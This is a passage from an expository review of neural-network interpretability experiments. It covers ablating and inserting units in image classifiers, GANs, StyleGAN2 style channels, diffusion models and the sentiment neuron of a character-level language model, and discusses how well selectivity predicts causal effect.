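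Kawamura and colleagues silenced 26 neurons that classical music and jazz had in common. The intact model had classified both genres perfectly, and they report an unexpected improvement on country and pop. They suggest that the model had relied too heavily on these neurons and so misclassified some country and pop recordings. Silencing random neurons changed nothing, so the 26 neurons clearly had some influence, but there is no sign that the model needed them to recognize classical music or jazz. The dataset has only 100 recordings per genre, so the improvement may also come from a handful of recordings.

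### Face-selective units

Faces have attracted particular attention because damage to certain regions of the human brain can impair face recognition but leave recognition of other things largely intact. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for a similar effect in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They used pictures from brain-imaging research to identify units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's output to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and set all the units selective for one category to zero throughout the network.

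ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. For the ten worst-affected classes, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) fell by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units instead raised it by 2.4 points for the same classes. Prince and colleagues used separate images to pick the ten classes and to measure the damage, so the large drop is not just a result of picking classes whose scores happened to fall by chance. Removing equally large random sets of units produced no meaningful differences between classes. The selective sets were large, though, and in one late layer 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four categories.

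AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model that handles images, sound and text (*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B further so that units with similar responses would lie close together on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. When they suppressed the 10% of units most selective for faces in the part of the model that processes images, face identification fell almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories reduced face identification only modestly.

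For a given set of units, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the average activation on faces minus the average on everything else, and subtracted that difference while the model ran, which is not ablation in the usual sense. If a unit averages 6 on faces and 2 on other pictures, the difference is 4. Subtracting 4 when the picture shows a face typically brings the unit back to 2, its average for other pictures. Subtracting 4 when the picture shows a chair takes it to about −2, which may be lower than it ever goes by itself. The method disturbs the model on every picture, so it is more notable that accuracy on the other categories held up. However, pushing units away from their face response may harm face recognition more than simply removing their information would.

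They also added the difference instead of subtracting it. When they did this to 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed. Doing the same to body, scene or object units had a similar but much weaker effect.

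## Removing and inserting objects in a generative adversarial network

When researchers change a unit's value in an image generator, they can see which objects vanish or appear in the picture, whereas removing a unit from a classifier can only change its labels. Bau and colleagues changed generator units this way in *GAN Dissection* in 2018 and again in 2020, in the same work in which they removed the snow and mountain units from VGG-16.

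### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photographs and learns to tell them apart. Meanwhile, training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. *Deep learning in neuroimaging data analysis* describes the ideal end point as a discriminator that does no better than chance. The photographs have no labels, so the training data doesn't identify trees, doors or any other objects.

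Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, a design that Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2018. Each generator they used produces one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. It passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers, and the feature maps grow from 4 by 4 activations to 256 by 256, the size of the finished picture. Most of the experiments changed units in layer 4, which has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 map. Each of the 64 positions in a map therefore corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although later layers also mix information from neighbouring positions.

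A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree in the input photograph, but a unit in layer 4 of a generator becomes active before the image exists, so it can't be detecting a tree.

Layer 4 must contain information about where the trees will be, though, because the later layers compute the picture only from its activations. Bau and colleagues wanted to know how the layer encodes this information. A small group of units might control the trees, with the rest having little influence on them, or the information might be spread over all 512 units.

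### Matching units to objects

They first looked for units whose activity matched an object. The generated pictures had no human-drawn outlines, so they used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. It could recognize 336 classes of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials. They then calculated each unit's IoU with each concept, as in the 2017 work on classifiers.

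The 2018 work chose a separate activation threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept, so that whether the unit was above the threshold was as informative as possible about whether the concept was present. The measure of informativeness was the mutual information between the two divided by their joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about both. This ratio is 1 if each fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The 2020 work used the simpler top-1% rule.

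One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the table unit did not simply correspond to a fixed pattern of pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) also lists three units in a church generator: a tree unit with an IoU of 0.32, a grass unit with 0.25 and a dome unit with only 0.07.

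Several units often matched the same object. In the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in layer 3 matched tables or parts of tables. In the living-room generator, 65 units in layer 4, about one in eight, matched sofas. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle of the network. The first layer had almost none, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours instead of objects.

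To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to name what the units in layer 4 of the living-room generator responded to. People agreed on a name for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and most raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. For one of the other five, people chose "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated the unit most. Across 1,000 images, the unit was more often active on ceilings, so a unit's strongest responses alone can be misleading about what it usually responds to.

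The segmentation network can also mislabel images, especially unrealistic ones. It labeled parts of distorted images from an older bedroom generator as sky, ground and buildings. Since the same kind of network is used to measure the results of the interventions, a change that spoils the picture might alter the measured amount of "tree" by causing segmentation errors rather than by adding or removing trees.

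### The average causal effect

Bau and colleagues forced groups of units off and on to test whether the matching units produce the objects. They turned units off by setting their activations to zero, and turned them on by setting each unit to its average activation at positions where the object was present.

The average causal effect compares the two results:

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on is the picture with the units forced on, and x_off is the picture with them forced off. The function s marks where the segmentation network finds the object, and E is the average over many random inputs and positions. To compare common objects with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divided by the object's usual share of the picture.

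Suppose trees usually cover 10% of the picture, 16% when the tree units are on and 4% when they are off. The difference of 12 percentage points, divided by 10%, gives a score of 1.2. A group that raised the share to 22% when on, but left it at 10% when off, would also score 1.2. The score doesn't show that the usual trees depend partly on the first group and not at all on the second, so it helps to know the effects of turning the units on and off separately.

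Suppressing and amplifying the same neurons can have very unequal effects. *OrthoEraser* (2026) tested both on neurons associated with sensitive content in a text-to-image model. Suppressing the neurons' influence reduced detections of such content from 646 to 5, while amplifying the neurons raised detections only to 691.

### Choosing 20 units

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for small groups. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. They therefore gave every unit a coefficient α between 0 and 1 that determined how strongly the intervention affected it. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α. A partial insertion replaces it with

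α × constant + (1 − α) × activation

If α is 0.25, the activation is 4 and the constant is 8, then ablation lowers the activation to 3 and insertion raises it to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.

Because the coefficients vary smoothly, they can be improved by small repeated steps, much as training improves weights. The generator's own weights stay fixed. The steps reduce the quantity

−δ + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The first part favours a large causal effect, and the second discourages involving more units than necessary. At the end, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

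For a rare object, most positions give the procedure no useful information. In a church picture, for example, forcing units on in the sky will not produce a door, whatever the coefficients are. Bau and colleagues therefore chose positions for the search so that half already contained the object, which ablation could remove. The other half did not contain it, but would have if every unit in the layer had been set to its constant. For the final measurements, they ablated units across the whole picture and forced them on at positions drawn uniformly from it.

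Units found in this way were chosen for their effect. If ablating them removes trees, then a small group of units can control trees, but this doesn't show that looking for selective units would have found that group. Ranking units by IoU uses only observation, so ablating the top-ranked units is a fairer test of whether selectivity predicts an effect. The two ways of choosing units are not independent, because the search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit starts at 1.

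### Removing trees

In 2018, Bau and colleagues ablated larger and larger sets of tree units from layer 4 of the church generator, comparing units chosen by IoU with units chosen by effect. As they ablated more units, the trees shrank further and the buildings remained. The search by effect starts from the IoU ranking and can improve on it, so one would expect the units it chooses to remove more of the trees.

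In the 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues used only the IoU ranking. Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees, about 4% of the layer, removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 random pictures. The pictures had fewer trees, and the remaining ones were smaller. Other objects were unchanged, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

This is good evidence that selective units can have a large and specific effect, because these 20 units were not chosen based on what happened when they were turned off. Turning them off still leaves nearly half of the tree pixels in place. The remaining trees must depend on other units in the layer, including units that match trees less closely.

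After the tree units were removed, the picture showed walls and windows where a tree had hidden part of a church. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes more of the scene than it displays, including details behind the trees. That may be right, but the later layers run again after the ablation, so they may produce the wall only then, from signals in layer 4 that a building continues across that part of the scene. In either case, the remaining units already held the information needed for a plausible wall.

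### Objects that only shrink

Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues used the search by effect to choose 20 units for each of five objects. Ablating the units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser when their units were ablated, but rarely disappeared.

How easily an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, windows only became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

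Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional an object is in a scene. A conference room may or may not have curtains, but it nearly always has chairs, so the generator did not have to learn to produce conference rooms without chairs. They explain bedroom windows similarly, noting that modern building codes require them.

Redundancy could produce the same result. If 25 units contribute to curtains and 100 contribute to tables, ablating 20 will remove far more of the curtains than of the tables. The two explanations are compatible, because a generator might well have more units for objects that are essential to every scene. Ablating larger groups could separate them by showing whether the tables eventually disappear while the rest of the room stays intact.

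### Inserting doors

In the best-known insertion experiment, in 2018, Bau and colleagues used 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator, chosen by their effect on the output. At a single position in the feature map, they set these units to their average values for doors. This usually produced a door if the position was on the wall of a building. The units and their values were the same each time, but the door's size, style and orientation suited the building. Where there was already a small door, the insertion could enlarge it.

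The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree. In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured this more thoroughly. They picked the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors, set them to their top-1% values at every position in 10,000 pictures (640,000 insertions), and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared readily in buildings, especially over an existing window, and almost never in trees or sky.

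The door experiment mainly tests insertion. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) also shows doors being removed by ablation, but does not quantify the effect. The results therefore show that these units can produce a door in a suitable place, but provide much less evidence about how far the generator's ordinary doors depend on them.

They also show how much sufficiency depends on the other units. Forcing the door units on produces a door at positions where the rest of the layer is already set up for a wall, but not where it is set up for sky. Averaging over all positions would hide this difference, since a church picture contains a lot of sky. The dependence resembles the earlier example, where a bed unit raises the bedroom score only if a lamp unit is also active.

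To see where the effect was lost, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at layer 4 and measured how much the activations changed in each later layer, relative to their usual size. The change was small at first, grew from layer to layer, and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the insertion had changed the activations more near buildings than near trees or sky. They describe the later layers as vetoing an unsuitable door, but say they do not know how these layers suppress the signal.

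The word "veto" suggests that some later unit actively cancels the door. Alternatively, drawing a door may require activity that a wall provides and the sky doesn't. Either way, the dependence on context comes from the later layers' weights, since the inserted values are always the same. In a doctoral thesis, Bau (2021) later edited such weights directly, changing learned rules about how particular parts of objects look.

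Bau and colleagues also turned the method into a painting program, GANpaint. Each button corresponds to 20 units for one concept, such as grass or a dome. Painting forces those units on under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, painting a dome over a steeple replaced the steeple. Bau and colleagues warn on the project's page that the program does not always do what the user wants, because objects appear only where they fit.

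### Artifact units

Generators sometimes produce defects, or artifacts, such as patches of meaningless texture. Bau and colleagues looked for units associated with these defects, just as they had for objects. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they viewed the ten pictures out of 1,000 in which the unit was most active. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units whose pictures had obvious defects.

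They then ablated these 20 units and measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The FID compares the averages and spread of the activations that real and generated images produce in a late layer of an existing image classifier. Lower is better, and identical statistics give 0. With a single activation, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real photographs had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had 4 and 1, it would be (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The FID uses many activations and also compares how they vary together.

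Ablating the artifact units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the original or the altered picture looked more realistic. People chose the altered picture 72.4% of the time when the artifact units were ablated, and 49.9% of the time when random units were ablated. *On the Units of GANs* reports the same pattern with different figures. The FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and people chose the altered picture 79.0% of the time.

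The comparison with random units makes this one of the cleaner results, because it rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would improve the pictures. However, the improvement is not typical of the generator's output. The 10,000 test pictures were ones that strongly activated the artifact units, whereas many ordinary pictures have little to repair.

Bau and colleagues also tried finding artifact units automatically. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, calculated the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked. Ablating the automatically chosen units lowered the FID to 27.6, nearly as much as ablating the human-chosen ones, and ablating all 30 units from the two lists lowered it to 26.1.

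In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested the automatic method on more generators. They labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and collected 1,000 defective ones from each. They then compared the FID-based choice of units with their own method, which trains a classifier to recognize defective pictures, marks the regions that most influence its decision and ranks units by their IoU with those regions.

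| Pictures | FID, churches | FID, bedrooms | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unaltered | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units chosen by IoU with defects ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Normal, unaltered | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

Ablating the units chosen by FID helped on churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, even worse than ablating random units. Choosing by IoU did better on all three, although the gain on faces was small. Random ablation did harm here, unlike in the 2018 experiment, possibly because Tousi and colleagues ablated 20% of the units, compared with Bau and colleagues' 4%.

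Choosing units by FID can go wrong because a unit can score badly when its pictures are unusual as a group, even if none of them is defective. In one of the paper's examples, a unit in layer 6 of the church generator had the fifth-worst FID score among 512 units, yet the pictures that activated it looked natural.

Each type of defect also involved several units. Ablating the top 20 units from either ranking failed to remove a texture error on one church, because neither set included all the units associated with the error. Ablating 15 units that Tousi and colleagues had picked by hand for that error did remove it. In another picture, ablating more units gradually shrank a stain in the sky but also degraded the trees and the church.

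Weakening the chosen units in several successive layers worked better than setting them to zero in one. This lowered the FID for churches to 23.96, close to that of normal pictures. People who relabelled the repaired pictures judged about half of them normal. Some of the improvement came from simplifying the picture, and in a few portraits the method removed a person's glasses along with the defect in the background.

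Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, used no labels. They noticed that neurons in defective regions were often active for only a narrow range of random inputs, and they weakened the units that showed this pattern most strongly. They scored each image for realism because the FID describes a whole collection and can miss poor individual images. Realism rose in all four generators of a later design, StyleGAN2, though for horses it rose only from 1.053 to 1.054. In Progressive GANs, it rose slightly for faces but fell for bedrooms and churches, where Jeong and colleagues thought the defects were too severe for simple ablation.

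### Groups and single units

Nearly all of these interventions change a group of units at once. According to the project's page, unit 365 of the church generator draws trees and unit 43 draws domes, but the tree experiment ablated 20 units together. A result like 53.3% could come from a few powerful units while the rest do little, or from small contributions by all 20. Bau and colleagues chose each unit for its own match with trees, so the experiment connects individual selectivity with a causal effect, but it measures that effect only for the group. Later work on other generators looked for single channels that could control part of a picture.

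Unit 314 in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, which matched parts of windows, shows why one unit may not be enough. Bau and colleagues compared its peak activation in 800 pictures with large windows and 800 without. A threshold on this activation identified which pictures had a large window with 78.2% accuracy, so the unit was clearly selective. But many pictures had large windows when the unit was not active.

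Ablating an inactive unit changes little or nothing, so unit 314 was not needed for those windows. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can also produce windows. Unit 314 may still contribute to the windows that appear when it is active, but its selectivity alone doesn't show how much.

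## Single channels and neurons in later image generators

The tree and door experiments in Progressive GANs changed about 20 units at once, so they did not show whether a single unit can control part of a picture. In StyleGAN2, a later generator, one unit is often enough to control a small feature such as grey hair or a smile.

### Style channels in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 is also a GAN, but it uses its random numbers differently. A small network first turns them into a list of 512 numbers, called w. Each layer of the generator then uses w to compute one number for each of its feature maps, and this number scales the map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls these scaling numbers style channels.

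Changing a style channel multiplies one unit, a feature map, by the same factor across the whole picture. If the map has activations of 0, 1 and 3 at three positions, doubling its style channel makes them 0, 2 and 6, so the effect appears wherever the map is active.

A generator that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images of faces has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 3,040 belong to layers that convert feature maps into colours, and changing them alters the colours of the whole picture. The other 6,048 scale the feature maps. A single number in w influences the style channels of every layer, so changing it usually alters several aspects of the picture at once.

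### Channels with a local effect

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect only one region of the picture. In 1,000 generated pictures, they calculated how strongly a tiny change to each channel would alter each part of the picture. They then compared the most affected parts with regions that a segmentation network had marked, such as hair or mouth. They counted a channel as locally active if the area it affected overlapped most with the same region in the majority of pictures, and at least twice as often as with any other region.

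| Generator | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | Clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | Windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | Beds |

This search selects channels by their effect, so it doesn't test whether a channel's selectivity predicts its effect. It also shows where a channel acts but not what it does there. Wu and colleagues judged by eye whether the ten most localized channels for each facial region controlled something meaningful. All ten eyebrow channels did, compared with only four of the ten ear channels. Different ear channels controlled whether the ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

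### Channels selective for an attribute

In their other search, Wu and colleagues started from selectivity. For each of 26 facial attributes, they collected 1,000 generated pictures that clearly showed it. They calculated how many standard deviations each channel's average in these pictures lay from its average over all pictures, then divided that distance by the channel's spread among the examples. A channel that is typically 2 standard deviations above average in pictures of grey-haired people, with a spread of 0.5, scores 4. They then changed each of the 30 highest-scoring channels and looked at the result.

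For 16 of the 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obviously changing others. For 14 of those 16, the top-scoring channel did this. Channel 286 in layer 11 controlled grey hair, for example, and channel 501 in layer 6 controlled smiling. This is fairly strong evidence that selectivity can predict a specific effect, because the ranking used only observation. The ranking could have failed, since all the style channels are computed from the same w and so tend to vary together.

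Several channels could control the same attribute. Wu and colleagues found eight that control bangs, each producing a different hairstyle. Conversely, channel 479 in layer 12 scored highest for both black and blond hair, presumably because high values produce one colour and low values the other.

For the remaining ten attributes, such as "chubby" and "young", the researchers found no single channel without side effects. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own channels, so making a face look older requires changing several. The ranking also missed some channels, including one for arched eyebrows (channel 30 in layer 9) that the researchers had already found in their search for local effects.

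In *FairStyle*, Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022) selected channels directly by their effect on a classifier. They took 128 random pictures and, for each channel they tested, made two versions of every picture, one with 10 added to the channel and one with 10 subtracted. For each attribute, they chose the channel that caused the largest average difference in the classifier's score.

Karakas and colleagues used these channels to correct imbalances in the generator's pictures. Only about 20% of its faces had glasses, so they added a constant to the chosen channel in every picture and adjusted it until about half the faces had them. They measured imbalance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split, which is 0 when exactly half the pictures have glasses. Across 10,000 pictures, it fell from 0.180 to 0. Because the same constant left half the faces without glasses, the channel's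 effect must depend on the rest of the generator's activity, as with the door units.

One channel was also enough to balance gender, smiling and age. Wu and colleagues found no single channel for "young", but they required a channel that didn't change other attributes. Karakas and colleagues only required a large change in the classifier's score for age, so a channel that adds both wrinkles and glasses could meet their requirement but not Wu and colleagues'.

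Changing the channels did little harm to image quality. The FID rose from 14.11 to 14.72 when Karakas and colleagues balanced two attributes at once. They expected a small rise because the balanced pictures no longer match the proportions in the training data.

### Measuring side effects

To compare side effects, Wu and colleagues proposed a measure called Attribute Dependency. They change a picture until a classifier's raw score for the target attribute moves by a set amount. They then record how far the scores for the other attributes moved, dividing each change by that score's usual standard deviation. The mean version averages these changes and the max version takes the largest. If turning hair grey moves three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, the mean is 0.3 and the max is 0.6.

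GANSpace and InterFaceGAN change many channels together. On 3,000 pictures, single channels had lower mean and maximum scores than both methods for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, found that editing a single channel often changes too little of the image. When they used one channel to add a goatee, the beard was incomplete because the channel's feature map was active in only part of the area where a beard belongs. Multiplying the channel's activations can't fill in the rest, since this has little effect where they are near zero.

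Wang and colleagues therefore changed several style channels and also adjusted the preceding layer, so that the feature maps were active throughout the target region. They tested how often each method could raise the classifier's score by one standard deviation while the picture still looked realistic. They also measured region purity, the share of the total pixel change that fell inside the target region. Each cell gives results for bangs, bushy eyebrows and black hair, in that order.

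| What changes | Success rate | Mean Attribute Dependency (lower is better) | Region purity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction in w (InterFaceGAN) | 95%, 96%, 93% | 0.25, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.69, 0.05, 0.52 |
| A direction in one layer's style channels (InterFaceGAN) | 89%, 88%, 86% | 0.24, 0.15, 0.22 | 0.62, 0.10, 0.57 |
| One style channel (StyleSpace) | 78%, 84%, 58% | 0.25, 0.11, 0.16 | 0.77, 0.31, 0.78 |
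| Several channels plus adjusted feature maps | 97%, 93%, 84% | 0.20, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.91, 0.58, 0.86 |

For black hair, changing the single channel failed on 42% of the pictures. It had smaller side effects than moving along a direction in w for eyebrows and black hair, but not for bangs. Wang and colleagues' method did better than the single channel on every measure, but it changes both the number of channels and the feature maps, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes. For grey hair, their method changed only the one style channel that Wu and colleagues had found, along with the feature maps.

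### Neurons that trigger memorized images

Diffusion models generate a picture from random noise by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides each step through cross-attention layers, which pass information from the text to different parts of the picture.

These models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when given its original caption. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts known to cause such copying. They searched the "value" neurons of the cross-attention layers, which compute the information that the picture receives from the text. These neurons' activations depend on the prompt but not on the picture.

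The method needs a quick test for copying. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but with a memorized prompt the model moves towards the same picture whatever the noise, and this is already visible in the first step. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore compared the first step across ten random starts and counted a prompt as memorized if the similarity exceeded a threshold based on 50,000 other prompts.

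They then searched for the neurons in two stages:

1. They set to zero every neuron whose activation on the memorized prompt was more than five standard deviations from its average on ordinary prompts. If the similarity stayed above the threshold, they relaxed this limit step by step and also added the most active neurons in each layer.
2. They switched the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then individually. They kept a neuron on the list only if switching it back on made the copying return.

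For prompts that reproduced a whole image, the first stage left a median of 26.5 neurons and the second left a median of 4. Two thirds of these prompts needed five or fewer neurons, and 28 needed only one. Prompts that reproduced only part of an image, such as its layout, needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of them needed 50 or more.

For prompts that had reproduced a whole training image, switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to that image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Two neurons in the first value layer, numbers 25 and 221, accounted for 17% of these prompts. Neuron 25 was involved in copying pictures of people, and neuron 221 in copying podcast covers.

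Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 neurons, and image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. They measured quality with the FID and a similar score, both of which could miss damage limited to a few kinds of picture.

These neurons differ from units selective for a visual concept, such as the tree units. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose neurons that responded unusually strongly to a particular prompt. With those neurons switched off, the model still produced pictures that fitted the prompt, but no longer the same picture every time. Hintersdorf and colleagues treat the search for concept neurons as a separate question and suggest adapting their method to it.

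Hintersdorf and Struppek later helped revise the conclusion that these neurons store the images. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues showed in *Finding DoRI* (2025) that after the neurons are switched off, the model can still reproduce nearly all the memorized images from inputs other than the original prompts. The same was largely true of the method in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), which also removes a small part of the network. Different inputs that led to the same image also produced quite different activations. The neurons are necessary for reproducing the image from its original caption, but the image seems to be stored more widely across the network.

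Evidence on concept neurons in Stable Diffusion is mixed. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 neurons associated with Van Gogh removed the painter's style but also harmed unrelated pictures. Switching off all 14 neurons associated with dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

Shared neurons could explain the harm to other pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the neurons that respond to each of 40 concepts and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between the sets. The IoU reached 0.71 even for some concepts from different categories, which is equivalent to two sets of 100 neurons sharing 83.

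### Diffusion transformers

Newer image generators often use a diffusion transformer, which represents each small patch of the picture as a list of numbers. A channel is one position in that list, across all patches. Recent work confirms that a few channels can have a large effect on the picture, but unlike the style channels, the most influential ones do not correspond to single concepts.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, studied channels with extremely large activations, such as channel 810 in Stable Diffusion 3. This channel's activation stays near 150 whatever the prompt, so the channel is not selective for any concept, although the activation grows as the noise is removed. Setting such channels to zero in one layer preserved the picture's content and layout but removed fine detail in areas such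 as eyes and hair. The altered picture scored better in only 2.8% and 7.8% of comparisons on two automatic measures of visual quality, while neither version had much advantage on two measures of how well the picture matched the prompt.

Because the channel's value is always near 150, setting it to zero could do this damage even if the channel carries no information about detail. Replacing the value with its average at the same step would be a fairer test.

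Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, dispute that these channels affect only detail. In five diffusion transformers, they set the channels with the largest average activations to zero, and both image quality and the match with the prompt collapsed. Zeroing the same number of the least active channels had little effect. They intervened in every layer, whereas Gan and colleagues changed only one layer, which may explain much of the disagreement.

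Turri and colleagues also copied channels from one picture's computation into another's, within the region of the main subject. This moved content from the first picture into the second, which damage to the network alone could not explain. But the best results came from copying 1,024 channels in four of the models and 512 in the fifth, so the experiment shows little about what any single channel does.

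Individual neurons inside the layers may be more specific. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found that most were harder to interpret than features learned by a separate network, which are typically combinations of neurons, but a few responded very consistently to one kind of image region. Based on the images that activate these few neurons, the paper suggests that they are likely to affect the picture. *DifFRACT* (2026) does test effects by intervening in FLUX.1, a large diffusion transformer, but it changes learned features rather than single neurons.

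## Fixing the sentiment unit of a character-level language model

Before the single-channel edits in StyleGAN2, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever did something similar with text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), they reported that one unit of a language model tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit's value, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

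There is strong evidence that the unit's value reveals the sentiment of a review, and reasonable evidence that changing this value shifts what the model writes. But the model also keeps information about sentiment outside this unit, although Radford and colleagues came close to claiming that it doesn't.

### A network with a running memory

The network read text one byte at a time, which in ordinary English means one character at a time, and predicted the next byte. It was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that carries a memory forward as it reads. Each unit stores one number. At every character, the network computes a new value for the unit and two fractions, called gates, that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new value to add:

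new memory = keep × old memory + add × new value

If a unit's memory is 0.8, the two fractions are 0.9 and 0.5, and the new value is −1, the memory becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.22. If the first fraction stays near 1 and the second near 0, the memory lasts for many characters. The gates and the new value depend on the current character and on the previous outputs of all the units, so every unit can influence the others. Radford and colleagues used a variant, the multiplicative LSTM, in which each character has its own way of updating the memory.

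The network had a single layer of 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. By the end, its average loss was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 46% every time.

### How a sparse classifier exposed the unit

To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the final memory value of each of its 4,096 units, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the review is positive.

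The researchers trained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

An L1 penalty is good at finding an informative unit but reveals little about the other units. Suppose two units carry the same signal, but it is slightly stronger in the first, so the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the first or 1.1 on the second. The penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the first unit, so the second gets a weight of zero even though it would have done just as well.

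The evidence that the unit responds to sentiment is very good. On IMDB film reviews, a histogram of its final values has two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The network was trained on product reviews, so the unit's response also carries over to film reviews.

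The unit's value changes as the network reads. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply, and it often changes again at the end of a sentence. In a sentence containing "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

### Holding the unit at plus or minus 1

When the model generates text, it picks each character according to its predictions and then reads that character as its next input. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit's value at 1 or −1 throughout this process.

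Radford and colleagues print five random samples for each setting. With the unit at 1, the samples include praise for a hammock and a recommendation for a pair of trousers. With the unit at −1, they include a complaint about a blank package with no barcode, described as "A waste of time and money". Three of the five negative samples also contain praise. One begins "Great little item" and then says it was hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that the praise may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

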